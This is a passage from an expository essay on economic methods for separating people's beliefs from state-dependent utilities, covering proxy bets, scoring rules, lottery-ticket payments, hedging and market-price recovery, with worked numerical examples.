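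The same reasoning works for any number of states. Actual bets reveal the product *p*(*s*)*u<sub>s</sub>* for each state, and the hypothetical bets reveal *q*(*s*)*u<sub>s</sub>*, where *q* is the stipulated probability. Dividing the first by the second cancels the utilities. Because the analyst has fixed *q*, rescaling the utilities can't be offset by adjusting the probabilities in the hypothetical bets, so it would change those choices.

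Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed a system of this kind in 1983. It uses hypothetical choices under one set of probabilities, which the analyst selects. Karni and Mongin object in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (2000) that this selection is arbitrary and that the system therefore doesn't guarantee a unique belief. Mr Smith's answers might imply different relative utilities when he supposes that the risk is 0.8 than when he supposes that it is 0.3.

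Karni and Schmeidler's 1981 system does guarantee uniqueness. In it, people rank lotteries over combinations of a state and an outcome, such as an even chance of "my wife lives and I have 50 dollars" or "my wife dies and I have 500 dollars". Such lotteries can give the states any probabilities, so one utility scale has to fit them all. Karni and Mongin add that the resulting probabilities may differ from Anscombe and Aumann's even when a person's preferences look state-independent. In that case, Karni and Mongin regard Karni and Schmeidler's probabilities as the person's beliefs. For Mr Smith, the probability of death would then be 1/2, not 1/3.

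But nobody can offer Mr Smith these choices, and Baccelli classes his answers about them as verbal reports, which the revealed-preference tradition does not accept as evidence. Mr Smith may also find it hard to set aside what he believes, especially if he is a surgeon who knows the procedure. Suppose he gives her death a probability of 0.5, is asked to assume 0.8, and moves only halfway, to 0.65. If we assume he is using 0.8, we will infer that he gives her death a probability of about 0.68 instead of 0.5.

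### People who can influence the state

Jacques Drèze instead considered people who can affect which state occurs, first in 1961 and more fully in 1987. Economists call this *moral hazard*, a term from insurance, where a customer with a generous policy may take less care to prevent a loss.

Drèze dropped Anscombe and Aumann's assumption that people don't mind whether a roulette lottery is drawn before or after the horse race it depends on. As Karni explains, Drèze interpreted a strict preference for learning the lottery's result before the race as a sign that the person thinks she can influence the race. If she knows what she stands to win, she can decide which horse to help.

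Consider a student who will pass an exam with probability 0.8 if she studies and 0.4 if she does not. Assume for now that studying is no burden. Passing is worth 100 dollars to her in itself, and a dollar is worth half as much to her if she fails. We offer her bets that pay *x* dollars if she passes and *y* if she fails. She will study as long as passing leaves her better off than failing:

$$x + 100 > \tfrac12 y, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad y < 2x + 200$$

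When she intends to study, a dollar paid on passing has a weight of 0.8 and a dollar paid on failing 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so she will give up 8 dollars on failing for 1 on passing. When she does not intend to study, the weights are 0.4 and 0.3, and the rate is 4 to 3. An analyst who offers her enough bets will find that the rate changes along the line *y* = 2*x* + 200, even without seeing whether she studies. Along that line, 2 more dollars on failing offset 1 more dollar on passing, so a dollar must be worth half as much to her if she fails. Dividing the two rates by 2 gives odds of passing of 4 to 1 and 2 to 3, the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 we started with.

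Rescaling fails here because the same factors would have to work for both probabilities. We still have to divide the new weights by their total, which is now 0.8γ<sub>pass</sub> + 0.2γ<sub>fail</sub> when the student studies and 0.4γ<sub>pass</sub> + 0.6γ<sub>fail</sub> when she does not. If these totals differ, dividing by them changes her ranking of the bets. They are equal only if the two factors are equal, and then the probabilities don't change.

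Baccelli proves a general version. With *n* states, the person must use at least *n* linearly independent sets of probabilities, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. In one of his examples, three sets are not enough for three states. The person can bring about the probabilities (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (1/8, 1/2, 3/8) or (1/12, 2/3, 1/4), but the second set is the average of the other two. Multiplying the probabilities of the three states by 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively turns every set into a different but equally valid one.

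The proof assumes that all ways of influencing the state are equally burdensome to the person, which Baccelli calls a major restriction. Studying, for example, is usually more work than not studying. He also has to assume that utility doesn't depend on which bet the person holds, because otherwise the original ambiguity would return for each bet separately.

The method is also least useful when someone cares very strongly about the state. If Mr Smith could improve his wife's chances, he would surely do all he could, whatever bet he held. His bets would then reflect only one set of probabilities, and we could rescale them as before. Tsakas adds that the method cannot reveal what someone believes about a settled fact, because nobody can influence it.

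Drèze thought choices could separate beliefs from state-dependent utilities only if people could influence the state. Baccelli disagrees, because some people use different probabilities for different bets without influencing the state. A cautious person who thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5 might use 0.3 to value a bet on rain and 0.5 to value a bet against it. Drèze's mathematics also applies to her. However, these figures may reflect her dislike of uncertainty as well as her beliefs. Baccelli concludes that the problem remains unsolved for someone who maximises ordinary expected utility and cannot influence the state.

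### Plans with actions, test results and bets

Karni combines influence with new information. He has people rank complete plans, which state what they would do and how they would bet after each possible signal, and also if no signal arrived. For example, a man waiting for a cholesterol test could plan whether to diet and what insurance to buy after each result. If a person's ranking of such plans meets Karni's axioms, its value is

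$$\sum_x \mu(x)\Big[\sum_\theta \pi(\theta \mid x,a_x)\,u(b_x(\theta),\theta) + v(a_x)\Big]$$

Here *x* is the test result, μ(*x*) is its probability, and *a<sub>x</sub>* and *b<sub>x</sub>* are the action and bet planned for that result. The letter θ stands for what eventually happens to his health, which Karni calls the *effect*. The last term, *v*, is the direct benefit or burden of the action, such as the nuisance of a diet.

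To separate belief from utility, Karni looks for *constant-utility bets*, which leave a person equally well off whatever happens. Suppose the man values good health itself at 100 dollars, and a dollar is worth half as much to him after a heart attack. A bet that pays 50 dollars if he stays healthy and 300 if he has a heart attack then gives him a utility of 150 either way.

An analyst can recognise such a bet from the man's plans. Let dieting raise his chance of staying healthy by 0.1 after a good test result and by 0.4 after a bad one, and let the nuisance of the diet be 5 units. Without a bet, dieting is worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 units to him after a good result and 35 after a bad one. With the bet, he no longer gains anything from staying healthy, so dieting is worth −5 whatever the result. The analyst can look for bets that make his preference between actions equally strong after every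 signal. (The analyst measures how strong it is by how much he would give up in other parts of the plan.)

In Karni's theory, Savage's assumption about constant acts becomes a hypothesis we can test by observing choices. Like Drèze's approach, Karni's uniqueness result requires the person's actions to change the probabilities. If no action affected the man's health, we could rescale the probabilities without changing his ranking of actions.

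The theory is demanding because the person must rank long lists of contingent plans. It also requires that for every bet there be a constant-utility bet the person likes just as much. Karni acknowledges that constant-utility bets may not exist, for example if no payment after a heart attack could make up for the loss of health. The same might well be true of Mr Smith and his wife's death. Karni also assumes that signals change beliefs but not tastes. A bad test result could violate this assumption by making the man care less about money.

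### Using information and choice frequencies

Jay Lu's *Bayesian Identification* (2019) combines a person's ranking of acts before they receive information with the frequencies of their choices afterwards. This method doesn't require people to influence anything.

The walker's choices fit a prior probability of rain of either 0.6 or 0.2. If her forecast is right on 80 percent of rainy mornings and 80 percent of dry ones, a forecast of rain changes these probabilities to 6/7 and 1/2, as before, and a forecast of dry weather changes them to 3/11 and 1/17. Her choices after each forecast still fit both accounts.

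But if she updates by Bayes' rule, her probabilities after the forecasts must average to her prior. Suppose she hears a forecast of rain, and so takes her umbrella, on 56 percent of mornings. For the first account, the average is 0.56 × 6/7 + 0.44 × 3/11 = 0.6, which equals its prior. For the second, the average is about 0.31 but the prior is 0.2, so we can reject that account.

This simple version assumes that she expects forecasts of rain as often as they actually come. Suppose it rains on 60 percent of mornings but she thinks it rains on only 20 percent. She will still hear a forecast of rain on 56 percent of mornings, so we will wrongly conclude that her prior is 0.6. Tsakas considers Lu's approach very promising, partly because it also works for settled facts, but he notes that it may need a large dataset.

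We can learn more about mistaken beliefs if we also record outcomes. Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, gives the example of an employer who hires applicants from one group more often than those from another. The employer may wrongly think the first group does better work, or may prefer to hire from it. Data on job performance can show that the groups do equally well, but the hiring gap alone fits both explanations. Duraj proves that data on choices from many different sets of options, together with the outcomes, can identify incorrect beliefs. But the proof assumes that utility is state-independent, so it doesn't help with Mr Smith's case.

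A more recent result concerns *rational inattention*, the theory that people decide how much to find out by weighing the benefit against the cost of paying attention. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, ask what an analyst can learn about such people if their prior beliefs are unknown and possibly wrong. Imagine a shopper choosing between two phone plans. She knows the prices but would have to study the plans to find out how good they are. In this model, the log odds that she chooses plan A are

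$$\ln\frac{P_A}{P_B} = \ln\frac{P_A^0}{P_B^0} + \frac{v_A - v_B}{\lambda}$$

where *v* is the actual payoff from a plan and λ is the cost of a unit of information. *P*<sup>0</sup> is the probability of choosing a plan averaged over everything the shopper thought possible beforehand, so her prior affects only the first term on the right. If A's actual advantage increases by 2 units and the log odds increase by 4, λ must be 0.5, whatever she expected. Here the shopper must not have known about the increase in advance. A change in price, which she does know about, also changes the first term, and the size of that change depends on her prior.

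Kristensen and Zhu show that a wider set of choices can reveal the whole prior, even if it is wrong, as long as people who look alike in the data don't differ in ways the analyst cannot see. If they do, the analyst can recover the prior only by assuming that it is not too far from the truth. Such differences are common in real data, and the assumption rules out the large errors we may be looking for. The analyst must also know in advance which variables affect the known payoffs, the uncertain payoffs and the cost of information.

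### Betting on a proxy

Tsakas uses ordinary bets but adds a second uncertain event, which he calls a *proxy*. In his main example, the proxy for whether the paralysed husband will recover is whether he received an experimental drug. His wife knows that he had a 0.5 chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo, but she is not told which he got.

We ask her to bet on whether he received the drug, under two conditions. The first bets count only if he recovers. Suppose she is then indifferent between winning 100 dollars if he received the drug and a 60 percent chance of winning 100 dollars. Both options pay only if he recovers, so it doesn't matter how much more a dollar would be worth to her in that case. Her probability that he received the drug, given that he recovers, is therefore 0.6. The other bets count only if he stays paralysed, and her choices among them show that she puts the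 probability at 0.3 in that case.

Let *m* be her probability that he will recover. Her overall probability that he received the drug must be 0.5, so

$$0.6\,m + 0.3\,(1-m) = 0.5, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad m = \tfrac23$$

No other value will do. If *m* were 1/2, for example, her overall probability that he received the drug would be 0.45, but she knows it is 0.5. We can now fill in all her beliefs:

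| | He recovers | He stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The figure of 2/3 includes the help she expects from the drug. To find what she would have believed without the trial, we need her belief given that he received the placebo, which is 0.27/0.50, or about 0.53.

We can then work out her utilities too. She was indifferent to the insurance policy described earlier, so *p* = 9/(9 + *r*), where *r* is the value of a dollar if he recovers relative to its value if he stays paralysed. With *p* at about 0.53, *r* is about 7.9. Tsakas uses conditional probabilities of 0.80 and 0.40 in his own example, which give a belief in recovery of 0.25 during the trial and 0.10 without it. A dollar would then have to be worth 81 times as much to her if her husband recovered. These numbers are only illustrative,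 but a result like that in a real study would make us question whether the assumptions were right.

The method depends on four conditions:

- The wife has no stake in the proxy once she knows the state. If her husband has recovered, it makes no difference to her whether he had the drug.
- Some result of the proxy leaves her belief as it would have been without the proxy. Here it is the placebo.
- She accepts the announced probability of 0.5.
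- The proxy is correlated with the state in her mind, so that the two conditional probabilities differ. With more than two states, there must be at least as many possible results of the proxy as there are states, and her conditional probabilities must be linearly independent.

If the first condition holds, ordinary choices can test the last. They can sometimes refute the other three but never confirm them. For instance, if she gave probabilities of 0.6 and 0.55, no belief about recovery could make the average 0.5, so at least one of the conditions would have to be false.

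The first condition would fail if the drug had lasting side effects that changed how useful money was to the couple. Suppose that, if he recovered, a dollar would be worth only two thirds as much to her with the drug as without it. Her bets would then suggest a conditional probability of 0.5 instead of 0.6, and we would calculate that she was certain he would recover. Even a small error in her answers, such as saying 0.55 instead of 0.6, would raise our estimate of her belief from 0.67 to 0.80. The weaker she thinks the drug is, the closer together her two answers will be, and the more such errors will matter.

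Tsakas also assumes that the husband doesn't know he is in the trial, since hope alone might help him recover. But real trials normally need the patient's consent. If he did know, the placebo might raise his wife's hopes, so her belief given the placebo would no longer be the one we want to measure.

There are other proxies. We could tell the wife that a doctor has predicted recovery, but that there is a 0.5 chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are worthless. Or we could ask about a harmless gene that half of all men carry and that is known to be linked to recovery. Tsakas also suggests using facts about a population in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022). To find out what share of the vote a candidate's adviser expects, an analyst could use the known proportion of women among voters as a proxy. Many questions probably have a reasonable proxy, but we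 need to check each proxy for hidden stakes.

### Which remedy is most practical?

Each remedy drops the assumption that utility is the same in every state but assumes that something else stays fixed. The stipulated probabilities must not change how Mr Smith values money, and the test result must not change the patient's tastes. The wife must not care about the drug once she knows whether her husband has recovered. I think this last condition is usually the easiest to defend, because the analyst can choose the proxy with it in mind.

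Tsakas's method also needs the least data. With two states, it needs only two conditional probabilities, and the person can bet real money on them. Lu's approach may need many repeated choices, and Karni's requires a ranking of whole plans. Drèze's approach could use real bets, but it works only for states that people can influence and would influence differently depending on what they had to gain.

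None of these methods has become standard. According to Tsakas, almost all the methods economists use to measure beliefs still assume that utility is state-independent. He blames the complexity of the data that earlier alternatives need, but his own paper is theoretical and leaves several practical problems for later. People may update their beliefs badly, be unsure what they believe, or struggle to reason about bets that count only under some condition. The earlier version of his paper suggests measuring each person's updating errors separately and correcting for them, which would require more data. Rational-inattention models have been used more, with several applications in economics and marketing, but Kristensen and Zhu find very little theory on what an analyst can learn from such data.

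## Does paying people for accurate forecasts reveal what they believe?

Economists often find out how likely someone thinks an event is by asking them, and paying more the closer the answer is to what then happens. The payment formula is called a *scoring rule*. This method needs only one answer per event, so it is far less demanding than most of the methods in the previous section. But Tsakas (2021) points out in *Identification of misreported beliefs* that a scoring rule is a menu of bets, and reporting a number amounts to choosing one of them. The answer can therefore depend on utility as well as belief.

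### The quadratic scoring rule

The best-known formula comes from a 1950 article by Glenn Brier on checking weather forecasts. Suppose we ask a woman for the probability of rain and pay her 1 dollar minus the square of her error. If she reports *r*, she gets 1 − (1 − *r*)² if it rains and 1 − *r*² if it stays dry. If she believes that rain has probability *p*, her average payment is

$$p\,[1-(1-r)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-r^2] = 1 - p(1-p) - (r-p)^2$$

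Only the last term depends on her report, and it lowers her average payment unless *r* = *p*. If she cares only about the average payment, she will tell the truth. With a belief of 0.80, an honest report brings 96 cents if it rains and 36 cents if it doesn't, or 84 cents on average. A small lie costs her little, since a report of 0.70 still brings 83 cents on average.

Now suppose her utility for money is curved. Raising her report a little adds to her payment in the rain at a rate of 2(1 − *r*) and reduces her payment in dry weather at a rate of 2*r*. At her best report the two effects on expected utility balance, so

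$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{u'(1-(1-r)^2)}{u'(1-r^2)}$$

Here *u*′ is marginal utility, the value to her of a little more money. Her reported odds equal her true odds times the ratio of her marginal utilities in the two states.

If her utility is the square root of the payment, a belief of 0.80 leads to a report of about 0.74. She will then have 93 cents if it rains and 45 cents if it doesn't, so an extra cent is worth only 0.7 times as much to her if it rains. She therefore reports odds of 2.8 to 1, although she believes the odds are 4 to 1. A risk-seeking person with the same belief, whose utility is the square of the payment, reports that rain is certain. According to *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, Winkler and Murphy found in 1970 that, for some specific utility functions, risk-averse people report close to equal probabilities and risk-seeking people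 report very extreme ones.

These calculations treat the payment as all the money she has. If she thought of it as an addition to 100 dollars of savings, she would report 0.7995 under the square-root rule, and we could ignore the problem. But participants in experiments tend to report probabilities too close to one half, and researchers came to see this as a sign of risk aversion.

### Payment in lottery tickets

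*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) keeps the formula but pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. The experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the woman wins if her squared error is smaller than that number. A report of 0.80 now gives her a 96 percent chance of the prize if it rains and a 36 percent chance if it doesn't.

With only two possible outcomes, her expected utility is

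$$u(\text{no prize}) + \Pr(\text{win})\times\big[u(\text{prize}) - u(\text{no prize})\big]$$

The curvature of her utility affects only the bracketed term, which her report cannot change. Whatever her attitude to risk, she does best by maximising her chance of winning, which means reporting *p*. This is true even if she doesn't maximise expected utility, as long as she always prefers a higher chance of the prize to a lower one.

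An earlier version of the paper, Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2010), describes an experiment with 153 students in Japan. They knew how many balls of each colour an urn contained and had to state the probability of drawing a given colour. The root mean squared error was about 10 percentage points under the binarized rule, which pays in lottery tickets, and 13 under the quadratic rule. More risk-averse students gave answers closer to 50 percent under the quadratic rule, but not under the binarized rule. These results favoured lottery tickets, whereas earlier work by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink had found that paying in lottery tickets made people behave less like risk-neutral agents than paying in money did. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, obtained the same ranking of the two rules when each participant faced only one of them.

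### Does showing people the incentives help?

A rule can do better than the quadratic rule and still work badly. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether the lottery tickets encourage people to tell the truth. Students in Pittsburgh learned the chance, such as 3 in 10 or 8 in 10, that a random draw would select a red urn over a blue one. They then had to report the probability that it had selected the red urn, for a prize of 8 dollars, so the right answer was the number they had just read.

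Each group of about 60 students heard that accurate reporting gave the best chance of winning. The groups differed in what else they learned about the payment. The table shows the percentage of reports in each category that were false.

| What participants learned | False reports, all cases | False reports when the true chance was not 0.5 | Of which, moved towards 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning for each report | 41.5 | 52.8 | 28.3 |
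| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5 | 39.8 | 16.9 |
| How the prize draw works, in words | 24.5 | 27.8 | 10.8 |
| Only that accuracy is best | 21.7 | 20.3 | 5.8 |

(The last column is also a percentage of all reports where the true chance was not 0.5.) Showing people the incentives roughly doubled the rate of false reports. Another group was not given the figures at the start but saw its chance of winning after each round. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two.

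Misreporting is tempting because it can make the prize depend less on the urn's color while barely lowering the overall chance of winning. If someone knows that red has a 0.8 chance but reports 0.7, her chance of winning falls by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and rises by 15 if it is blue, which lowers her overall chance by only 1 point. Some participants explained that they stayed at 50 percent because it gave them a 75 percent chance of the prize either way. Risk aversion, which the experimenters measured separately, did not predict who did this, so curved utility doesn't seem to be the cause. The calculator reduced the problem, which suggests that some people had trouble combining the two chances, but did not eliminate it.

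Danz and colleagues also offered 162 people the same pairs of lotteries without asking about beliefs. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When red had a 0.2 chance, about half chose a pair with more equal chances.

This bias can lead a researcher to mistake a difference in beliefs for a difference in tastes. An earlier study by Niederle and Vesterlund found that men enter competitive tournaments more often than equally able women, partly because they are more confident of winning. Danz and colleagues repeated it with two versions of the binarized rule. Without the detailed figures, men put their chance of winning 15 percentage points higher than women did, and allowing for beliefs cut the gap in entry from 26 points to 15. With the figures, the gap in confidence was only 4 points, and the gap in entry was 36 points before allowing for beliefs and 38 after.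 A researcher with only the second set of answers would have attributed the whole gap to something other than confidence, such as a taste for competition. The samples were small, with 74 and 68 people, and the difference between the two confidence gaps could be due to chance, though it is in the direction that a pull towards the centre would produce.

Methods other than the binarized rule have this problem too. In the same study, showing people the incentives of the quadratic rule raised the rate of false reports from 25.6 to 39.2 percent when the true chance was not 0.5. In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) reports a similar increase for another popular mechanism, which compares a person's answer with a randomly drawn number, and attributes the increase to misunderstanding. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024)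 conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful answers.

An experimenter could withhold the payment figures. Answers would improve, but mainly because participants took the experimenter's word that honesty pays, so it would be odd to credit the payment formula. Danz and colleagues suggest cruder questions with starker incentives, such as asking which outcome is most likely and paying only if it happens. The answers are less precise, but that may not matter if the researcher only needs to know whether a belief is above some threshold.

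### When the person has a stake

So far the participants have had no reason to care which urn came up. Suppose instead that winning the prize is worth *v*₁ to someone if the event occurs and *v*₀ if it doesn't. Under the binarized rule, her best report satisfies

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{v_1}{v_0}$$

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.80, but the prize is worth half as much to her if the event occurs. Her odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1, and she reports about 0.67. Paying her in lottery tickets cannot prevent this, because tickets make her utility linear in the chance of winning but do not make the prize equally valuable in both states. Her report is exactly the probability that Savage's method would assign her. Mr Smith, for example, would report 1/3 for his wife's death, although he believes the probability is 1/2.

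The stake may also be money. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988) shows that experts' other interests in the event they are forecasting can affect answers obtained through lotteries, scoring rules or promissory notes. Suppose a farmer gives a good harvest a probability of 0.80. She will have 400,000 dollars after a good harvest and 100,000 after a bad one, and her utility is the square root of her wealth. An extra dollar is worth half as much to her after a good harvest as after a bad one, so she too will report about 0.67 for a small prize, whether we pay her in cash or in lottery tickets.

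The direction of the error depends on the stake. The farmer understates the chance of the outcome she wants, because the payment is a kind of insurance. The wife of the paralysed man would overstate his chance of recovery, because she values money more if he recovers. Supporters of rival political parties often give very different forecasts of an election, and Tsakas notes that part of the difference may be exaggeration. Their forecasts may therefore not show how far apart their beliefs are.

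Karni and Safra (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Experimental Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities* that no scoring rule can elicit the probability of an event in which a person has a stake unless we know her utility function completely, as Hossain and Okui put the result. The reason is Karni's rescaling. From any menu of bets, someone who thinks the event has a probability of 0.80 and values money half as much if it occurs will make the same choice as someone who thinks the probability is 2/3 and values money equally either way. The same difficulty affects matching probabilities, in which a person states the known chance of winning that she finds as good as a bet on the event.

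Hossain and Okui acknowledge that their rule fails when the forecaster has a stake in the outcome, but they think this is unlikely to matter for random draws in a laboratory. That is reasonable for draws of coloured balls, though many beliefs economists want to measure are about health, income or elections, where people often have a stake.

### Measuring or swamping the stake

Jaffray and Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable*, propose two ways to deal with outside wealth that depends on the event. The first assumes that utility has an upper and a lower bound. A large enough gain then brings anyone's utility close to the upper bound, and a large enough loss brings it close to the lower bound, whatever their initial wealth.

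Suppose, for example, that the farmer has a bounded utility function, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*w*/100</sup>), where *w* is her wealth in thousands of dollars. We offer her a bet in which she gains a certain sum if the harvest is good and loses the same sum if it is bad, and find the known chance of winning that she thinks equally attractive. With 100,000 dollars at stake, this chance is 0.30, far below her belief of 0.80. With 500,000 it is 0.75, and with a million it is 0.80. The method works in this example, but nobody is going to run an experiment with stakes that large. Tsakas objects that the method needs either enormous payments or hypothetical ones, and says that its proposers recognised this.

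*Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni 1999) also covers people whose utility itself varies with the state. For them, very large prizes can reveal beliefs from bets alone only if the distance from utility's floor to its ceiling is the same in every state. Otherwise we could rescale the utilities as before. Jaffray and Karni's second approach infers a person's outside wealth from their choices and uses it to correct their answers. That might work for the farmer, but not for Mr Smith, because his stake in his wife's survival isn't a sum of money.

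Tsakas's 2021 paper has a more modest aim, which is to find out whether someone has misreported and in which direction. Suppose a Democrat has just reported her probability that the Democratic candidate will win. We then offer her a choice between two tosses of a coin:

- Heads brings her a prize and also a donation from us to the Democratic campaign. Tails brings neither.
- Heads brings her the prize alone. Tails brings the donation alone.

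Both options give an even chance of the prize and an even chance of the donation. Only the first ever combines them. Let μ be her probability of a Democratic victory without the donation and μ̂ her slightly higher probability with it. The expected utility of the first option exceeds that of the second by

$$\tfrac12(\hat\mu-\mu)(v_1-v_0)$$

How much she wants the Democrat to win affects both options equally, so it doesn't change which one she prefers. She prefers the first option exactly when the prize is worth more to her after a Democratic victory than after a defeat, which is also when the scoring rule leads her to overstate the probability of a Democratic victory. If she prefers the second option, she has understated that probability.

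This takes only one extra question, and we don't need to know how much the donation would help. But if the donation would raise the chance of victory by only a tenth of a percentage point, the two options will be almost equally good, and the person could choose between them on a whim. An action with a larger effect would give a clearer answer, though it might be expensive or improper.

### Hedging inside an experiment

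Experimenters can accidentally give participants a stake in the event they forecast by also paying them for a decision whose payoff depends on it. Suppose a participant entrusts money to a partner and will lose it if the partner proves selfish. She can insure herself against that loss by overstating the chance of selfishness in her forecast.

Blanco, Engelmann, Koch and Normann (2010), in *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, compared this arrangement with one that pays for either the decision or the forecast, chosen at random. They found that hedging was not a major problem unless the opportunity was very prominent. Many participants hedged when the opportunity was easy to see and worth taking. Random payment is a good solution for stakes that the experimenter controls. It can't help with the farmer, because she still has her harvest when she is paid for her forecast.

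Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, combined an experiment with a theory that covers all risk-averse people and every *proper* scoring rule, meaning every rule that rewards a risk-neutral person for telling the truth. They examined the effects of larger payments, a financial stake in the event and a chance to hedge, and concluded that the resulting distortions are complex. Paying more for accuracy may therefore not solve the problem, because it gives people a stronger reason to think about the answer but also more money to protect by misreporting their beliefs.

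### Market prices

The same formula applies to financial markets. Suppose investors give a slump a probability of 0.2, and an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to them in a slump as in a boom. They will then value a claim to a dollar in a slump half as much as a claim to a dollar in a boom (0.2 × 2 = 0.4, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8). Anyone who read probabilities from these relative prices would conclude that a slump had a probability of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 1/3.

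Stephen Ross (2015), in *The Recovery Theorem*, argued that a full set of prices can separate the two. He assumed that the economy moves between a fixed list of states, and that the price in state *i* of a dollar next period in state *j* is

$$A_{ij} = \delta\,p_{ij}\,\frac{m_j}{m_i}$$

where δ measures patience, *p<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability of moving from *i* to *j*, and *m* is the value of an extra dollar in each state. Say that in a boom, a dollar in a future boom costs 64 cents and a dollar in a future slump costs 32 cents, while in a slump these prices are 16 and 48 cents. Let a dollar be worth *m* times as much in a slump as in a boom. Since the probabilities from each state must add up to 1,

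$$0.64 + \frac{0.32}{m} = \delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.16\,m + 0.48 = \delta$$

The only positive solution is *m* = 2, with δ = 0.8. The probability of a slump after a boom is then 0.32/(0.8 × 2) = 0.2, the correct value. A theorem about positive matrices guarantees a single positive solution for more states too, provided each state can eventually lead to every other. The method resembles Drèze's, because the same relative values must fit two different sets of probabilities.

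Ross's method depends on the assumption that the current state fixes the value of a dollar. Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2016) object in *Misspecified Recovery* that this rules out shocks with permanent effects. Suppose that a slump always has a probability of 0.2, but each slump permanently doubles the value of a dollar. With the same patience, the prices are now 64 and 32 cents in both states. Ross's equations then give *m* = 1 and a slump probability of 1/3, the same figure we would get by ignoring marginal utility, and nothing in the calculation would show the error. They also point out that many standard models of asset prices contain lasting shocks large enough to matter, so the probabilities that Ross's method recovers may still reflect investors' aversion to long-run risk.

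## Does it help to measure attitudes to risk on known odds first?

Bets and scored forecasts can mislead an analyst about people's beliefs, partly because the answers also depend on how people feel about risk. The analyst can measure those feelings separately with lotteries whose odds everyone knows. When a prize depends on a fair coin, the analyst already knows what the participant believes about the odds, so her choices reflect only how she values the money and the risk. The analyst can then work out her beliefs about other events from her bets on them.

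Suppose a woman is indifferent between 25 dollars and a 50 percent chance of 100 dollars. This fits a utility equal to the square root of the money, since 0.5 × √100 = 5 = √25. She values a ticket that pays 100 dollars if it rains at 36 dollars. If *p* is her belief in rain, then

$$p\sqrt{100} = \sqrt{36}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 0.60$$

An analyst who assumed risk neutrality would have put her belief at 0.36, and would have concluded that she expects a dry day.

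Besides curved utility, *probability weighting* could also explain her low valuation of the coin toss. Under probability weighting, a person acts as if a probability were larger or smaller than it is, even when she knows it exactly. In *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting* (2019), Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues used real-money lotteries in a representative household survey and found that people on average give small probabilities too much weight. People who overweighted them more also held less diversified investments.

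Suppose instead that the woman values money in proportion to its amount, but gives a 50 percent chance a weight of 0.25 and a 65 percent chance a weight of 0.36. She would still value the coin toss at 25 dollars and the rain ticket at 36, but her belief in rain would be 0.65. More lotteries can distinguish the two explanations. If we ask her to value a known 65 percent chance of 100 dollars, square-root utility predicts 42.25 dollars, and this weighting predicts 36.

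### Forecasts of the 2008 election

Andersen, Fountain and colleagues applied this approach to 140 students in Florida in the week before the 2008 American presidential election (*Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, a 2010 working paper that became a journal article in 2014). Each student made 45 choices between lotteries with stated odds and prizes of up to 100 dollars, and also reported probabilities for several events, including a Democratic victory. Half the students were paid for their reports under the quadratic scoring rule, and the other half under a rule whose penalty was proportional to the error.

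Andersen and colleagues then looked for the risk attitudes and beliefs that made all these choices and reports most likely. Beliefs about the election play no part in the lottery choices, so those choices reveal risk attitudes, which the analyst can use to interpret the reports. The results are averages for the group:

| Event | Average report | Estimated belief under expected utility | Estimated belief with probability weighting |
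|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat wins | 71% | 80% | 93% |
| Winner leads the popular vote by 5 points or more | 59% | 62% | 65% |
| Winner leads the popular vote by 10 points or more | 28% | 18% | 5% |

Correcting for risk aversion moves the estimates away from 50 percent. For example, a student who reports 71 percent under the quadratic rule gets 91.59 dollars if the Democrat wins and 49.59 if he loses. If her utility is the square root of the money, the formula from the previous section puts her belief at 77 percent.

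Correcting for risk under expected utility adds 9 points to the estimated probability of a Democratic victory, and allowing for weighting adds another 13, so the choice between the two models matters more than whether to correct for risk at all. The model with weighting fitted the lottery choices significantly better, but we can't check the model's estimate of 93 percent directly because nobody knows what the students believed. Prices on the Iowa prediction market implied a probability of about 85 percent. Andersen and colleagues argue that traders probably believed the probability was higher than that, because traders tend to dislike risk too.

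Economists are still working out how best to model choices between simple lotteries. *What Do We Really Know About Risk Preferences for Binary Lotteries?* (Farres, O'Donoghue and Sprenger, 2026) compares the risk premiums that several models imply and sets out an "upside potential" model. A new model of risk could change the beliefs we infer from existing data.

Estimating risk attitudes also makes the estimates of belief less precise. In one version of the calculation for the 5-point lead, the standard error was 0.079, but it fell to 0.054 when Andersen and colleagues treated their estimates of risk attitudes as exact. An analyst who assumes that people are risk-neutral will therefore overestimate how precisely their beliefs have been measured.

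### Correcting reports without a model of risk

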